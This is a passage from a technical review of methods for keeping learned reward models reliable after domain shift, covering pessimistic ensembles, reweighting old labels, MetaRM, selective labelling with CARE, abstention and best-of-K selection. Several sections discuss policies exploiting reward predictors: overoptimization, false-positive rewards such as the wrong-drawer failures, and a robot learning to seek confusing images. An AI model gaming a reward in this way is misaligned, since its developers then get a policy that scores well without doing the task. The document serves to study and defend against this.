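Here γ is an upper limit on the predictor's root-mean-square error on the data, ignoring any error that is constant for a given question. C is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the data-collecting policy would take the same action. For a policy that always picks one action, C is the square of the coverage coefficient from Tang and colleagues' bound.

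Suppose γ is 0.05. An action that made up 1 per cent of the data has a predicted reward of 0.9, and one that made up 25 per cent has 0.7. The penalties are 0.50 and 0.09, so the pessimistic policy picks the second action.

The regret of the pessimistic policy is at most 2γ√(C* − 1), where C* measures how rare the best action was in the data. The greedy policy's bound replaces C* with the corresponding value for the rarest action that any candidate predictor could rank first. The pessimistic policy avoids bad actions, so it does not need good data on them. If the best action made up 25 per cent of the data and the rarest such action 1 per cent, the bound is 0.17 for the pessimistic policy and 0.99 for the greedy one.

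Both quantities in the penalty cause problems after a domain shift. The value of γ has to hold in the target domain, where nobody has measured the error, and a cautious guess may be so large that the penalty outweighs the predictions. If the data come from a zero-shot policy that takes the best action only 1 per cent of the time, the pessimistic bound is also 0.99, and pessimism then discourages the behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to find.

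### Reweighting old labels

The most direct way to correct a predictor is to collect new labels as the policy changes, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends. Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit from old labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons between answers from the initial policy, and train the policy on it for 100,000 samples.
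2. For each old comparison, divide the probability of its two answers under the current policy by their probability under the initial one.
3. Retrain the reward model, using these ratios as weights.
4. Continue training the policy on the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy. Repeat from step 2 as often as needed.

If the current policy is ten times as likely as before to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 20. Weights can be far larger. If every token of two 50-token answers is e (about 2.7) times as likely as before, the weight is e¹⁰⁰, and that comparison would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001, which reduces e¹⁰⁰ to 1.11.

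They measured how often a larger reward model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers:

| Task and model | Standard training | With reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

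The improvement is consistent, but the reweighting seems to account for the smaller part of it. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6 per cent and the full method 71.7 per cent. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without changing the reward model, gave about two thirds of this gain, reaching 67.5 per cent. Nearly all the weights were close to 1, which also suggests that the reweighting had a small effect. The remaining 4.2 points come from one run, and results for this model varied by 2 or 3 points between runs.

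Moving the reference point is attractive in a new domain because it lets the policy move away from a bad starting point in stages. But it also removes the limit on how far the policy can move in total, so the reward predictor has to stay accurate further from its training data.

Reweighting old comparisons can help only if some of them resemble the policy's current answers. If only 1 per cent of 100,000 comparisons do, the correct weights for the rest are close to zero, and the reward model effectively trains on 1,000.

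A domain shift multiplies each weight by another factor, the question's frequency in the target domain divided by its frequency in the source. Ackermann and colleagues omit this factor because their questions come from the same distribution throughout. When a robot moves from a simulator to a real camera, the old data contains no real images to weight more heavily. Flattening the weights avoids extreme values but brings back most of the old reward model. Reweighting can therefore address policy-induced shift within the range of the old data, but not a move to images or questions outside that range.

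The method also requires the initial policy's probability for every labelled answer, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation. Data sets assembled from several unknown models do not include these probabilities.

### Meta-learned correction

MetaRM uses unlabelled answers from the new distribution. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, start from the observation that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same question move closer together as PPO changes the policy. Each training step of MetaRM does the following:

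1. Score several new answers to the same question, and compute a measure J that grows with the differences between their scores.
2. Make a temporary copy of the reward model with its weights shifted to increase J.
3. Compute the copy's error on old labelled comparisons, and the direction that would reduce it.
4. Move the original model's weights in that direction, and discard the copy.

As a result, the model learns more from old comparisons that also help to separate the new answers. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training accounts for how a model would behave after a further update.

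Dou and colleagues alternated this correction with PPO and compared each round's policy with the model from before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often people preferred the new policy's answer, over 100 questions per task:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
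| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Each round also included more PPO, so these figures do not separate the effect of the correction from that of further training. The declines after the peak are each small enough to be noise, but they appear in all three tasks and in GPT-4's judgements too. The correction may have delayed overoptimization without removing it.

Dou and colleagues also used unlabelled answers to questions from other data sets, much as one would in a target domain, and report better results than with other ways of training the reward model. The weakness is that J measures how far apart the scores are, not their order. J is the same whether the reward model gives a wrong answer 0.9 and a right one 0.1 or the reverse. Only the old labels determine the order, so the method works if what distinguished good answers in the source still distinguishes them in the target.

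### Measuring success with target labels

Labels from the target domain do not depend on such assumptions, but they are expensive. To distinguish two success rates p₁ and p₂ at 5 per cent significance with 80 per cent power, the number of episodes per policy is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 60 per cent takes about 385 trials per policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 356 for 60 and 70 per cent. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, reports that robot studies typically use only 10 to 20 trials, and calculates that about 380 are needed to measure one policy's success rate to within 5 percentage points.

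Choosing the best of six checkpoints with 385 episodes each would take more than 2,300 episodes, nearly half as many as a whole *CriticHack* training run. Early stopping based on labels is therefore practical only when the differences between checkpoints are large.

Two techniques reduce the number of episodes needed to compare two policies. One is to start both policies from the same positions and compare them pair by pair. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 as the number of pairs needed to detect a difference of 20 points. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 235 pairs if the policies' outcomes differ on 30 per cent of the starting positions. The other technique is a sequential test, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* reports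 a saving of up to 32 per cent for one such test. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to scores that give partial credit, which carry more information per episode.

The frozen predictor can also reduce the number of human labels needed for a precise estimate. Suppose it gives 2,000 attempts an average score of 0.70, and people label 100 of them, chosen at random. If the predictor's scores on those 100 are 0.18 too high on average, the corrected estimate of the average human label is 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52. If the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03, compared with 0.05 from the 100 labels alone. The correction remains valid if the predictor is bad, but it no longer reduces the number of labels needed.

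### Where to spend labels

False positives are concentrated among the highest-scoring attempts, so a random sample is a poor way to find them. An operator can label the highest-scoring attempts as a separate batch, as long as the operator still estimates the success rate from the random sample alone.

For the check before training, *CriticHack* used between 120 and 512 labelled attempts by the initial policy. The labels for its drawer-task success classifier covered a wider range of behaviour, because three quarters of them came from attempts collected in earlier rounds of development, including some by policies that had already trained on a learned reward. Those policies' attempts show the mistakes that optimization tends to produce, which the initial policy's attempts may not.

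A few labels can also help choose between existing reward models. Huang and colleagues assume several reward models of unknown quality and a limited number of human comparisons. They train a policy on each reward model and prefer the policy whose answers win most often against those of the policy that is still learning. They prove that, under a KL penalty, a policy with a nearly optimal score also covers the best policy's answers well, so its data are useful for further learning. They tested a simplified version on summarization.

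Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which using ensemble disagreement to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Selective labelling for language models

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study which questions without known answers are worth labeling. They start from training on the majority vote and measure a label's value as the square root of the summed squared changes it would make to the GRPO advantages.

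In the earlier example, where a wrong answer won the vote by 18 responses to 10, obtaining the true answer changes the advantages by 10.6 on this measure. The change would be 5.7 if none of the 32 responses had been correct, and 0 if the majority had been right. Labels are therefore most valuable for questions where the vote is wrong but some responses are right.

Nobody can calculate this before buying the label, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it during training. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the most reliable votes as they are. The second estimates the value of a label for the remaining questions. CARE buys labels for the most valuable ones, up to 20 per cent of all questions, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

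| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, where the votes were most divided | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, chosen by their true value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random 20 per cent of questions was no better than labelling none, because wrong votes on the other 80 per cent still caused training to collapse. Performance improved when the researchers trained only on the labelled questions. CARE also beat the version that knew the true value of every label but kept all the remaining votes. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out unreliable rewards.

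Other studies needed even fewer labels. *TraPO* (2025) came close to the performance of full supervision with labels on 10 per cent of the data, and Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, report surpassing full supervision with the same share. In all three studies, however, the labels came from the questions the policy was training on, so the results do not show whether labels from another domain would work as well.

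### Abstention

CARE and TRUER both sometimes withhold the reward when they do not trust it. This assumes that low confidence goes with error.

Both methods use GRPO, where equal rewards within a group cancel out. In SAC, a reward of 0 still affects training. If the normal reward is −1 per step, a robot that gets 0 whenever the predictor's confidence is low will learn to seek out confusing images. Steps with low-confidence predictions therefore have to be left out of the replay buffer. The critic then has no data for those states, so its value estimates there are unreliable and may be too high.

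Abstention also changes which situations the policy learns from. The predictor is most likely to abstain in the unfamiliar situations that remain difficult after a domain shift, so the policy improves mainly where it already performed best. A confidence threshold chosen in the source domain may also be unsuitable for the target domain. The predictor will abstain on every image if all real images look unfamiliar, or on none if it gives its wrong predictions high confidence.

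### Ranking and filtering

The last option is to leave the policy unchanged and use the predictor to choose among its attempts, so a false positive affects only one choice.

For an ensemble whose average error behaves like normally distributed noise with variance v, Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the highest-scoring of K answers loses, on average, at most

2√(2v ln K)

compared with choosing the truly best one. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.41 for 8 answers and 0.53 for 32, so it grows slowly with the amount of search. The result depends on the errors having no long tail of very high scores, which domain shift could produce. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty for unfamiliar answers and proves that this improves selection, though only in a deliberately simplified setting. In a new domain, such a penalty helps only if it can tell unfamiliar answers from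 the unfamiliarity of everything else.

Selection has to happen every time the policy runs. A language model can discard 31 answers and keep one, but a robot cannot undo knocking over a glass. The robot therefore has to compare plans before acting, which requires a simulator or world model that introduces further errors.

Filtering avoids the feedback loop of reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy once on its highest-scoring attempts. According to the survey of robotic reward models, the best predictors are good enough for this. If the fine-tuned policy exactly reproduces the distribution of the top 10 per cent of attempts, its KL divergence from the original policy is ln 10, or about 2.3. Each further round can add as much again, so repeated filtering brings the feedback loop back.

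### Which errors each method can catch

| Method | Needed from the target domain | Errors it can limit | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Nothing, or labels to choose the stopping point | Overestimates far from the initial policy's behaviour | False positives the initial policy already produces |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Nothing | Errors on which the predictors disagree | Errors they share |
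| Reweighting old labels | The current policy's probabilities for the old answers | Errors caused by fitting the initial policy's answers too closely | Errors on inputs unlike any old example |
| Meta-learned correction | Unlabelled answers | Scores that have become too similar | Scores in the wrong order |
| Target labels | Human or measured outcomes | Any error that appears in the labelled sample | Rare errors and those that appear later |
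| Abstention | Nothing, or labels to set the threshold | Errors made with low confidence | Confident errors |
| Ranking or filtering | Several attempts per task | Growth of errors through repeated training | High-scoring failures among the attempts |

Several of these methods would not catch the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*. For example, Robometer and RoboReward both rewarded these failures, so an ensemble of the two would probably have rewarded them too.
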